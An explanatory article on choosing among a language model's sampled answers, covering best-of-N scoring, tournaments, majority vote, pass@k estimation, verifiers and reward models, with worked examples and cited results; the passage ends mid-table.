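# Choosing among several sampled answers from a language model by score or by tournament

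## Sampling several answers and keeping one

Best-of-N sampling and tournament selection are two ways of choosing one of a language model's answers to the same prompt. Best-of-N scores every answer and returns the one with the highest score. A tournament compares answers, usually two at a time, and returns the winner. Developers use both methods to get better results from a model without training it further, but they have to run the model many times. Both methods only help if the model can give different answers to the same prompt.

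### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits z into probabilities that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The software then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. T is the temperature, and raising it makes less likely tokens more likely to be drawn. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives an example where the text so far is "The dog chased" and the vocabulary has only three words. The logits are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". At T = 1 the probabilities are 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, so about one run in three continues with a word other than "cat". Halving the temperature raises the probability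 of "cat" to about 0.86 (rounded up to 0.90 in the paper), and doubling it lowers the probability to 0.50.

Each sampled token becomes part of the input for the next step, so an early difference between two runs affects the tokens that follow. On a mathematics problem, one run may set up an equation while another starts counting cases, and the two may reach different answers.

At T = 0, the model always takes the token with the largest logit instead of drawing one at random. This is usually called greedy decoding, and *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) treats it as equivalent to deterministic decoding. In practice, even this setting does not guarantee identical answers from a commercial model, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out. People who want varied answers still sample at a temperature above zero.

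Users are losing the ability to set the temperature on some models. According to Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort*, documentation for a web-programming framework, the newest Claude models and OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 on reject requests that set the temperature, while Gemini silently ignores the setting. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers' models, lists temperature among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports. Users can still get eight answers from these models by sending the same prompt eight times, but they cannot raise the temperature to make the answers more varied.

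### The pipeline

A selection pipeline samples N answers to a prompt x, evaluates them, and returns one. Each answer is a candidate, and the N candidates for one prompt form the pool. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (Tomihari and Ichikawa, 2026) denotes the pool by C = {c₁, …, c_N} and the output by ĉ. The output must satisfy ĉ ∈ C, which means the pipeline returns one of the candidates word for word.

Selection keeps one of the sampled answers unchanged, unlike revising and merging. A revising system gives the model criticism of a candidate and has it write a corrected version. A merging system shows the model several candidates and has it write a new answer that combines them. Either can produce a correct answer when every candidate is wrong, which selection cannot do. Tomihari and Ichikawa built a revising system that first selects a winner. If the evaluation looks doubtful, the system writes repaired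 versions of the winner and the runner-up, plus a fresh attempt, and selects again. They compared it with plain selection on eight benchmarks, using two models. The added repairs raised accuracy in nine of the sixteen combinations and lowered it in three, so writing new answers can also introduce errors.

In scored selection, also called best-of-N, a scorer gives each candidate a number without comparing it to the others. The scorer may be a reward model (a model trained to predict how good an answer is), a verifier (a model or program that estimates whether an answer is correct), a judge (a general language model prompted to evaluate answers) or a program that runs tests on generated code. Tournament selection needs only something that can pick the better of two candidates, usually a judge.

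Suppose the prompt is "A tray holds 6 rows of 4 eggs, and 5 eggs break. How many whole eggs are left?" The correct answer is 19. The model produces four candidates, and a scorer rates each from 0 to 1. All the numbers here are invented.

| Candidate | Final answer | What it did | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | forgot the broken eggs | 0.40 |
| B | 19 | correct | 0.81 |
| C | 19 | correct, by a longer route | 0.74 |
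| D | 29 | added instead of subtracting | 0.22 |

Scored selection returns B, which has the highest of the four scores. A knockout tournament starts with two semi-finals, A against B and C against D. If the judge decides both correctly, B meets C in the final, and the user gets a correct answer whichever wins. The knockout needs three comparisons (N − 1 for N candidates), while scoring needs four calls, but the judge has to read two candidates for each comparison.

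The two procedures also fail differently. If the scorer overrates A for its neat layout and gives it 0.90, that one error is enough for scored selection to return A. In the tournament, A would have to beat B and then C, so the judge would have to err twice. The second match adds less protection if the judge also favors neat layout, because it may well err in both matches for that reason.

Scoring and tournament methods can overlap. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) defines the basic scoring procedure as rating each of N candidates M separate times, which takes M × N calls, and choosing the one with the highest average. The paper's own method instead puts random groups of candidates into one prompt each and asks for a score for every candidate. The judge sees candidates side by side, as in a tournament, but the method still chooses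 the one with the highest score.

A third option is majority vote, or self-consistency, which extracts the final answer from each candidate and returns the most common one without evaluating quality. In the egg example, it returns 19, which occurs twice. A program must be able to recognise when two answers are the same, so the method suits numbers and multiple-choice letters but is hard to apply to essays.

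The correct answer can win the vote without an absolute majority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that voting can succeed even when a single sample is right only 30% of the time, provided that the wrong answers scatter. If seven different wrong answers each turn up 10% of the time, a large enough pool will almost certainly put the correct one first. But if one wrong answer accounts for 40% of samples, a larger pool makes that answer more likely to win. The guide's claim that accuracy rises monotonically with the number of samples therefore holds only for questions on which the correct answer is the most common one.

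### Measuring what a selector can gain

Where answers are plainly right or wrong, pass@1 is the chance that one sample is correct, and pass@N is the chance that at least one of N samples is correct. If each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the rest, then all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and

pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each sample is correct with probability p = 0.3 and N = 8 samples are drawn independently, all eight fail with probability 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.058, so pass@8 is about 94%. An oracle, a hypothetical selector that always picks a correct candidate when the pool contains one, would therefore raise accuracy from 30% to about 94% with no change to the model. Tomihari and Ichikawa prove that no real selector can do better than the oracle. For any prompt, the returned candidate can be correct only if the pool contains a correct one, so a selector's accuracy is at most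 pass@N on each prompt and therefore on average. This bound holds whether or not the samples are independent.

The 94% figure, however, depends on the samples being independent and on every question having the same p. Suppose the model solves half the questions in a test 60% of the time and can never solve the other half. Its pass@1 is again 30%, but its pass@8 is only about 50%, because more attempts don't help on the questions it can never solve. Pass@N on a benchmark therefore can't be predicted from average pass@1 alone and has to be measured by drawing the samples and counting.

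The difference between pass@1 and pass@5 remains large for the best current models. Buvanesh and colleagues compared the two using leaderboard results from Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of command-line tasks for AI agents. Pass@5 was higher than pass@1 by 13.0 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and by 20.9 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. An oracle choosing among five attempts would gain all of these points, while a real selector gains some of them.

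The share of the gap recovered expresses that part as a fraction:

share = (accuracy after selection − pass@1) / (pass@N − pass@1)

An oracle scores 1, and a selector that picks at random scores 0 on average. In the example with p = 0.3 and N = 8, a selector that returns a correct answer 62% of the time has recovered (62 − 30) / (94 − 30), or half the gap. The share can fall below zero if the selector picks wrong candidates more often than chance would. Tomihari and Ichikawa report one apparent case, with Google's Gemma 4 31B on the MATH-500 benchmark. The first candidate was correct on 98.6% of problems and the selected candidate on 98.4%, a difference of one problem in 500, which is too small to attribute to the selector. A selector has little room to improve accuracy when single samples are nearly always right. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the same model started at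 83.2%, and selecting from five candidates raised its accuracy to 87.6%.

The pairwise accuracy of a scorer or judge, written q, is the chance that it ranks a correct candidate above an incorrect one for the same prompt. Buvanesh and colleagues measure its complement, the ranking error, as the fraction of all correct–incorrect pairs in a pool in which the incorrect candidate scores at least as high.

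A high q makes a correct selection more likely but doesn't guarantee it, because the pipeline returns only the top-ranked candidate. A pool of eight candidates, two of them correct, has twelve correct–incorrect pairs. If one wrong candidate outranks both correct ones and the scorer orders the other ten pairs correctly, q is 83%, but the pipeline returns a wrong answer. If one correct candidate ranks first and the other ranks last, the pipeline returns a correct answer even though q is only 50%.

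### Early history

Best-of-N entered work on large language models as a by-product of research on learning from human preferences. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI trained a reward model on people's choices between pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They used it mainly to train a summarising model by reinforcement learning. As a simpler alternative, they sampled N summaries at temperature 0.7, with N between 8 and 512, and kept the one the reward model scored highest. They also tried scoring with ROUGE, an older measure of word overlap with a reference summary, instead of the reward model. Human approval peaked at a smaller N and a lower level with ROUGE than with the reward model, an early sign that the result depends on the scoring method.

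Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues applied the idea to questions with a definite answer in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (October 2021). They published GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems, and trained verifiers to predict whether a written solution reaches the correct result. For each test problem, the system sampled 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier ranked highest. This improved on ordinary fine-tuning by about as much as using a model thirty times the size. They also measured how often at least one of N guesses is correct, which they called test@N and is now called pass@N. With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy rose up to 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that happens to get a high score.

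In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to answer questions with the help of a text-based web browser. They sampled 4, 16 or 64 answers and used a reward model to choose one. Such answers have no single correct form, so they measured human preference instead of pass@N. People preferred the best of 64 answers from the largest model to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. With reinforcement learning against the same reward model, the preference rate was 58%. Nakano and colleagues suggest that selection did better partly because a system with many attempts can visit many more websites and evaluate afterwards which visits were useful.

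Majority vote followed in March 2022. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues sampled 40 worked solutions per problem and kept the most common final answer. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K from 56.5% with a single greedy answer to 74.4%. The method required no verifier or human labels, and a trained scorer now has to beat it to be worth using.

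In 2026 the model that writes the candidates often judges them too. Buvanesh and colleagues tested this with two small open models, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B. Each model generated 128 candidates per problem in mathematics, programming and puzzles, then evaluated its own candidates. Even with their best method, accuracy levelled off an average of 14.3 percentage points below pass@128, the share of problems for which at least one of the 128 candidates is correct.

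## Deciding whether selection can beat a single sample

Selection improves on a single sample when the sampled answers to a prompt include both right and wrong ones and the selector chooses a right one more often than a random pick would. A developer can check both conditions on a small set of prompts with known answers before building the full pipeline.

### Pools where the choice matters

A pool is all correct, all wrong or mixed. As long as the selector returns some candidate, it always succeeds on an all-correct pool and always fails on an all-wrong one. Its accuracy is therefore

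accuracy after selection = P(all correct) + P(mixed) × u

where u is the selector's success rate on mixed pools. A random pick succeeds on a mixed pool with probability m, the average share of correct candidates in such pools. Since a random pick from the pool is just a single sample, pass@1 = P(all correct) + P(mixed) × m. Subtracting gives

gain over a single sample = P(mixed) × (u − m)

Suppose 85% of pools are all correct, 12% are mixed and 3% are all wrong, and on average half the candidates in a mixed pool are correct. Pass@1 is then 91%, and no selector can exceed 97%. A selector that picks a correct answer in 90% of the mixed pools reaches 95.8%.

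*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a coarser split, in which accuracy is coverage (the chance that the pool contains a correct candidate) times conversion (the chance that the pipeline then returns one). In the example above, picking at random gives a conversion rate of 91/97, or 94%. Most of that comes from pools in which every candidate was correct, so a high conversion rate doesn't by itself show good selection.

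Real selectors sometimes return nothing, so they can fail even when every candidate is correct. Yang and colleagues had each of five lower-priced models write three programs for each of 100 competition problems, then read all three and choose one. Of the 500 submissions, 376 were correct, which was 8.6 percentage points worse than single attempts. Many of the losses occurred because the selection stage ended without a usable choice. Yang and colleagues then replayed the saved results, keeping the first nonempty program whenever the model failed to choose. This rule recovered 61 submissions at no extra cost, making the result 3.6 points better than single attempts.

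### Estimating pass@k from a larger sample

Selection can do no better than pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples is correct, where k is the planned pool size. Estimating it for one prompt as 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, where c is the number of correct answers in n samples, gives too low a value on average. Suppose the model answers a prompt correctly half the time and n = k = 2, so the true pass@2 is 0.75. The two samples contain zero, one or two correct answers with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the formula gives 0, 0.75 and 1 in these cases, so its average is 0.625.

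An unbiased estimate, which Hou credits to Chen, Tworek and colleagues' *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), is

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k wrong ones. The estimate is the fraction of k-sample pools that contain at least one correct answer. Each pool is a fair draw of k samples, so it contains a correct answer with probability pass@k, and the expected value of the estimate is therefore also pass@k. In the two-sample example the estimates are 0, 1 and 1, which average to 0.75 when weighted by their probabilities.

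With ten samples, three of them correct, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 91.7%. If fewer than k samples are wrong, every pool contains a correct one and the estimate is 1. The same counts give the fraction of pools that are all correct, C(c, k) / C(n, k). Subtracting the all-correct and all-wrong fractions from 1 gives the fraction that are mixed.

The method needs n to be at least k. A larger n makes the estimate less noisy, since at n = k each prompt contributes either 0 or 1. The benchmark figure is the average of the estimates over prompts.

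### Prompts of unequal difficulty

If a model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, each further sample multiplies the chance that every sample is wrong by 1 − p. Averaged over many prompts, that chance falls more slowly, because a few samples usually solve the easy prompts and the hard ones remain. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model released in 2024, whose average solve rate on a set of 128 problems from the MATH benchmark is 27%. If every problem were equally hard, pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten samples is correct, would be 96%. The measured solve rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

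Brown and colleagues (2024) found that the pass@N curve often follows a power law over several orders of magnitude, according to Iyengar's account. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) traced this to the large number of problems with very low success rates. A simple case shows how it works. Suppose success rates range evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts. The average chance that all N samples fail is then

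∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N dp = 1 / (N + 1)

Pass@1 is 50%, pass@9 is 90% and pass@99 is 99%. If every prompt had p = 0.5, nine samples would already give 99.8%.

The prompts still unsolved after N samples are mostly those with success rates below about 1/N. If the share of prompts with a success rate below x is proportional to x^α for small x, the share still unsolved falls roughly as N^(−α). A smaller α means that more prompts are very hard and that the unsolved share falls more slowly as N grows.

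Adding a second model often helps less than its own accuracy would suggest, because models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar estimates that splitting the samples between Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B would add 5 points on MATH if their failures were independent, but the actual gain was 1.6 points. The failures of newer software agents also overlap. All 175 systems whose results Iyengar examined failed on the same 26 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems.

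How much selection can help varies widely among current models and tasks. On the Terminal-Bench 4 results that Buvanesh and colleagues compared, recovering half the gap between pass@1 and pass@5 would add about 6.5 points for GPT-6 Astra and 10.5 for Claude Fable 5.1. On the programming problems that Yang and colleagues used, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 99 of 100 in a single attempt, so selection could add at most one. Having the model judge three of its own programs lowered the result to 96.

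### The condition for two candidates

With two candidates, the effect of selection depends only on p, the chance that a sample is correct, and the selector's pairwise accuracy q. Both candidates are correct with probability p², and exactly one is correct with probability 2p(1 − p). Accuracy after selection is therefore p² + 2p(1 − p)q. Subtracting the single-sample accuracy p gives

gain = p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

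Suppose each sample is independently correct with probability p, and the selector picks the correct answer with probability q when exactly one of two candidates is correct. Unless p is 0 or 1, selection beats a single sample exactly when q is above one half. With p = 0.3 and q = 0.8, accuracy rises by 0.21 × 0.6, or 12.6 points, to 42.6%. A perfect selector would gain 21 points, so this one achieves 60% of the possible gain, and in general the share is 2q − 1. The result holds whether the selector scores each candidate separately or compares the two directly. A knockout tournament repeats the same comparison over several rounds.

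If the scorer gives both candidates the same score and the pipeline picks at random, the tie should count as half a success in q. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) defines AUROC, a standard measure of how well a score separates two classes, the same way. But many evaluations pool answers to all prompts when computing AUROC, which can overstate q. A scorer can do well on the pooled measure by giving high scores to every answer on easy prompts, which doesn't help choose among answers to the same prompt. In software-agent data that Iyengar analysed, AUROC was 0.79 when pooled across issues but 0.75 within them.

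Even when q is measured within prompts, its average can mislead, because the gain on each prompt is also proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest when the model is right about half the time. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of easy prompts, with p = 0.98 and q = 0.9, and medium prompts, with p = 0.5 and q = 0.4. The average q is 0.65, well above one half, but selection gains only 1.6 points on the easy prompts and loses 5 on the medium ones, so overall accuracy falls by 1.7 points. Developers should therefore average the gains instead of q, or at least measure q on prompts where the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

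### Larger pools and graded quality

Essays and other open-ended answers vary in quality by degrees, and pools often hold more than two candidates. A more general condition covers both cases if the candidates are independent samples and no two have the same score.

Let V be a candidate's true quality and S its score. Let F be the cumulative distribution function of the scores for that prompt, so that F(S) is the candidate's percentile, the chance that another sample scores lower. A candidate wins a pool of n if the other n − 1 all score lower, which happens with probability F(S)^(n−1). Any of the n candidates can be the winner, so the expected quality of the chosen answer is

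n × E[V × F(S)^(n−1)]

Percentiles are uniform between 0 and 1, and the average of F(S)^(n−1) is therefore 1/n. This means that the expected quality of a single sample, E[V], can also be written as n × E[V] × E[F(S)^(n−1)]. Subtracting this from the quality of the chosen answer leaves a covariance:

gain = n × Cov(V, F(S)^(n−1))

Best-of-n beats a single sample on a prompt exactly when the covariance is positive, meaning that better answers tend to have higher values of F(S)^(n−1). Setting n = 2 and V to 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones gives p(1 − p)(2q − 1) again.

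The formula depends only on how the scores rank the answers, so doubling every score or adding ten points to each doesn't change the result. If the scores reflect how hard a prompt is but can't be used to rank the answers to it, the covariance is zero and selection does no better on average than a single sample.

The formula also shows why the highest scores matter most in large pools. The factor n × F(S)^(n−1) is a candidate's chance of becoming the output divided by its chance under a random pick.

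| Candidate's score percentile | n = 2 | n = 8 | n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.00000001 |
| 90th | 1.8 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| 99th | 2.0 | 7.5 | 23.4 |

With two candidates, one with a median score has an even chance of winning. With 32, a median candidate almost never wins, and the winner comes from the top tenth of the score distribution 97% of the time. The result then depends on how good the answers with the very highest scores are, and hardly at all on whether the scorer can tell a poor answer from a mediocre one.

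A q above one half guarantees a gain for two candidates but not for 32. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) describes selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. In its experiments, six reward models scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and generating model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. When they do, a few wrong answers can outscore all the correct ones, so accuracy may rise at first and then decline as the pool grows.

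The covariance formula doesn't apply directly when scores are tied, which often happens when a judge rates answers from 1 to 10. Iyengar derives the limit for this case. As N grows, at least one candidate almost certainly gets the top score, and accuracy approaches the share of top-scoring answers that are correct. If 80% of the answers that get a 10 on a prompt are correct, accuracy on that prompt approaches 80%, however well the judge separates the lower scores.

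### A verifier that passes or fails answers

The simplest scorer is a verifier that accepts or rejects each answer. Suppose a model is correct 30% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. The pipeline returns a random accepted answer. If the verifier accepts none, the result counts as a failure.

A sample is both correct and accepted with probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and wrong but accepted with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The verifier therefore accepts 41% of samples, and 0.27/0.41, or about 66%, of the accepted answers are correct. At least one of N samples passes with probability 1 − 0.59^N. Iyengar proves that accuracy is the product of the two:

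accuracy = (0.27 / 0.41) × (1 − 0.59^N)

Drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one answer is accepted, but it doesn't make an accepted answer more likely to be correct. Accuracy therefore levels off near 66%, even as the chance that the samples include a correct answer approaches 100%.

| N | Pass@N | Accuracy, failing if nothing passes | Accuracy, picking at random if nothing passes |
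|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 27.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 51.0% | 42.9% | 44.7% |
| 4 | 76.0% | 57.9% | 58.5% |
| 8 | 94.2% | 64.9% | 65.0% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 65.8% | 65.8% |

The last column agrees with the two-candidate formula. If ties count as half, this verifier has q = 0.85, so the gain at N = 2 is 0.21 × 0.7 = 0.147, or 14.7 points.

The rule for empty results matters most in small pools. With a single sample, a strict verifier can only lower accuracy, because it rejects some correct answers and there is no other answer to choose. Iyengar found this with a language-model verifier on SWE-bench Verified. With one attempt per issue, rejecting every patch that scored below 0.5 cut the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%.

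Rejecting more wrong answers usually raises the ceiling more than accepting more correct ones. In the example, accepting every correct answer would raise the ceiling only from 66% to 68%, while cutting the acceptance of wrong answers from 20% to 10% would raise it to 79%. *T1* (2025) proves, for a toy model in which right and wrong answers are equally likely, that best-of-N becomes more accurate for every N of at least two if the verifier rejects wrong answers more often.

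The ceiling also depends on the prompt. With the same verifier but p = 0.05, only 19% of accepted answers are correct, because many more of the sampled answers are wrong. On a benchmark, a developer has to calculate accuracy for each prompt and then average, and the acceptance rates may also change with difficulty.

For the same reason, results from small pools can be a poor guide to large ones. Iyengar fitted a power law to 32 samples per problem and used it to predict accuracy after selection for up to 8,192 samples. The predictions were off by 7.6 points on average, because the curve kept rising after real accuracy had levelled off. A version of the pass/fail formula that allowed for unequal difficulty was off by 1.9 points. However, this test favoured the formula because it used a simulated verifier built on the formula's assumptions. With real program tests as the verifier, the formula's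 advantage on one benchmark shrank to 0.6 points. The formula also treats candidates as independent samples, so it doesn't account for near-duplicates.

### The limit on resampling

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used this ceiling to challenge the hope that a weak model could match a strong one by resampling until an answer passed a test. The weak model cannot catch up if the share of its passing answers that are correct is lower than the strong model's single-sample accuracy, because resampling can find more passing answers but doesn't make the test more reliable.

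They tested the argument on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the verifier and the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to check whether a program was really correct. Of the programs that passed the original tests, a larger share were wrong when a weaker model had written them. For several of the weaker models, even unlimited sampling would have left accuracy below that of one attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison. One faulty program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

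Stroebl and colleagues also considered the harm done by wrong answers. They assigned a value of 1 to a correct program, a penalty to a wrong program that passed the tests, and zero to finding no passing program. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even if computation was free. The models found passing programs for the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts went to harder tasks, where a program that passed was more likely to be wrong.

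In the pass/fail example, an accepted answer is correct 66% of the time and wrong 34%, so acting on it beats returning nothing only if the harm from an error is less than about 1.9 times the benefit of a correct answer. For a single prompt with fixed acceptance rates, drawing more samples never changes whether acting on an accepted answer is worthwhile. The best number of attempts, N, is finite and nonzero only when the pipeline uses the same N for prompts of different difficulty.

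Stroebl and colleagues exempt proof checkers, which accept only valid proofs, from their argument. Their experiments covered only coding tasks with human-written tests, and much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests.

Iyengar later found that the share of wrong programs that pass the original HumanEval tests rises with model ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weaker models do worse, because they measured the share of *passing* programs that are wrong, and a strong model produces far fewer wrong programs. Suppose these two models were correct 10% and 90% of the time and every correct program passed. About 12% of the weak model's passing programs would then be wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. Because the pass rate for wrong programs varies with the model, developers should measure a verifier's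 error rates again whenever they change the generating model.

Yang and colleagues tested newer models on 100 programming problems. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93 in one attempt. OpenAI's smaller GPT-OSS-120B solved 91 in one attempt and 97 when it wrote two programs and kept the one that passed more of the public examples. It could overtake Opus because its single-attempt score was already close and the public examples were a good guide to correctness. GLM-5 rose from 66 to 81 with the same method, still well behind Opus. Using GPT-OSS-120B this way didn't save money, since two programs cost about 5.2 cents per problem, compared with 2.8 cents for one Opus answer.

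### Flipping a verifier's verdicts

In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) measured how quickly selection deteriorates as a verifier becomes less reliable. OLMo-2-0425-1B, an open model with one billion parameters, answered 512 GSM8K questions 32 times each. Hou weakened an exact grader by reversing a chosen percentage of its verdicts at random, and also tested a verifier that checked only whether the answer had the required format. Every verifier checked the same answers, and a single sample was correct 20.9% of the time.

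| Selection method | Accuracy with 32 candidates | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Exact grader | 0.772 | 100% |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 0.531 | 57% |
| 30% flipped | 0.287 | 14% |
| 50% flipped | 0.211 | 0% |
| Format check only | 0.213 | 1% |
| Majority vote, no verifier | 0.455 | 44% |

A verifier that is right 90% of the time loses almost half the available gain, because wrong answers usually outnumber correct ones. If three of the 32 answers to a question are correct and 10% of verdicts are flipped, an average of 2.7 correct answers and 2.9 wrong ones pass. A random choice among them is correct only about half the time. If 30% of verdicts are flipped, the verifier does much worse than majority vote.

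Losses are larger when questions vary in difficulty. If every question had a success rate of 20.9%, the pass/fail formula would give a ceiling of about 70% with 10% of verdicts flipped and 38% with 30% flipped. The measured results were 53% and 29%. In the real pool, about 23% of the questions had no correct answer among their samples, so even exact grading could not select one.

The format check fails for a different reason. It is consistent, but nearly all wrong answers pass it, as correct ones do. In a separate run with the same prompt on the GSM8K test set, 94.2% of answers had the right format but only 18.3% were correct. Keeping only the well-formed answers would raise the share of correct ones to just 19.4%, however many samples the model drew.

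Hou also used the flawed verifiers to train the model by reinforcement learning. With 10% of verdicts flipped, two training runs kept 91% and 106% of the improvement that the exact grader produced, whereas selection kept 57%. Training averages over many verdicts, so random errors largely cancel out, while selection relies on the verdicts for one pool. These errors were random and independent, but a trained reward model may make the same mistake on many similar answers, and Hou leaves open how far the results apply there.

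## Choosing a trained reward model or verifier

Trained scorers differ mainly in the labels they are trained on, which also shape the mistakes they make. Some learn from people's choices between two answers, some from whether a final answer was right, and some from judgements on each step of a solution.

### Preference reward models

A preference reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, each pair labeled with the answer that a person or another model preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual construction, in which developers take a pretrained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, the reward r.

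The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, connects rewards to choices. It assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the chosen answer gets a reward of 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the difference is 1.5, the predicted probability that the chosen answer is better is 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. Equal rewards give a loss of 0.69, and swapping the two rewards gives a loss of 1.70. The gradient that separates the rewards is proportional to the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome, which is 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the last. Training therefore adjusts the rewards most for pairs that the model has in the wrong order.

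The rewards have no fixed zero point, because adding 100 to both rewards in a pair leaves their difference and the loss unchanged. The added amount can vary from prompt to prompt, since the two answers in a pair share a prompt. A reward of 3 may therefore belong to the best answer in one pool and the worst in another. This doesn't affect selection within a pool, but a rule such as "accept any answer that scores above 3" needs testing on labelled examples first.

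### Outcome verifiers

An outcome verifier learns from individual solutions labelled right or wrong, as in Cobbe and colleagues (2021). Developers sample solutions to problems with known answers and label each solution right if its final answer matches the known one, and wrong otherwise. In the standard form, given in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the verifier outputs a score f between 0 and 1, and training minimises the binary cross-entropy. This loss is −log f for a correct solution and −log(1 − f) for a wrong one, so a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the solution is correct and 2.30 if it is wrong.

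A verifier's scores estimate the probability that a solution is correct, so they can be compared across prompts if the verifier is well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the solutions it scores at 0.7 are correct. However, a verifier can lower its cross-entropy loss without learning to rank solutions to the same question. If the generating model solves a question 10% of the time, scoring every solution at 0.1 gives an average loss of 0.33, compared with 0.69 for scoring them all at 0.5. The Bradley-Terry loss would stay at 0.69 for a verifier that gives every solution to a question the same score. Developers can also train verifiers with that loss by pairing correct and wrong solutions to the same question.

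The word "outcome" describes the label, but the verifier still reads the whole solution. Lee and colleagues tested this on solutions that reached the right answer despite a faulty step. When they replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions, the verifiers' performance dropped significantly, so the verifiers were doing more than recognising correct final answers.

### Process reward models

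A process reward model scores every step of a solution. Lightman and colleagues established the approach in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). People marked individual steps in mathematics solutions to create the paper's dataset, PRM800K, which remains a common source of training data.

Human labels are expensive, so developers often generate labels automatically. In Monte Carlo labelling, a model continues the solution several times from a given step, and the label depends on how many continuations reach the right answer. In judge labelling, a language model reads the solution and marks the faulty steps. Either way, training usually applies the cross-entropy loss to each step up to the first wrong one and ignores the rest.

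Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared the three kinds of labels in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They tested how well each process model chose among eight Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solutions to each problem in seven benchmarks, and how well it found the first error in solutions from ProcessBench.

| Labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | Error-finding score (F1) |
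|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The models rank in the opposite order on the two tests. Models often reach right answers through faulty steps, and a good step checker marks those solutions down, while best-of-N accuracy counts them as successes. On this evidence, a developer who needs only the final answer has little reason to pay for human step labels, but one who will show the working to students may prefer the model that finds errors. Majority vote scored 66.2%, higher than all three process models.

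Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions on which Monte Carlo and judge labels agreed on where the first error was, which left about 40% of the data. A model trained on this smaller set found errors about as well as one trained on the full set of judge labels.

### Turning step scores into one ranking

A process reward model scores each step of an answer, so the pipeline needs a rule for combining the step scores into one. *VersaPRM* (2025) defines rules that take the minimum, the last or the average step score. Lightman and colleagues also used the product. With the invented scores below, three of these rules each choose a different answer.

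| Candidate | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | **0.80** | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.99, 0.70, 0.90 | 0.70 | **0.62** | 0.90 |
| C | 0.95, 0.40, 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.37 | **0.98** |

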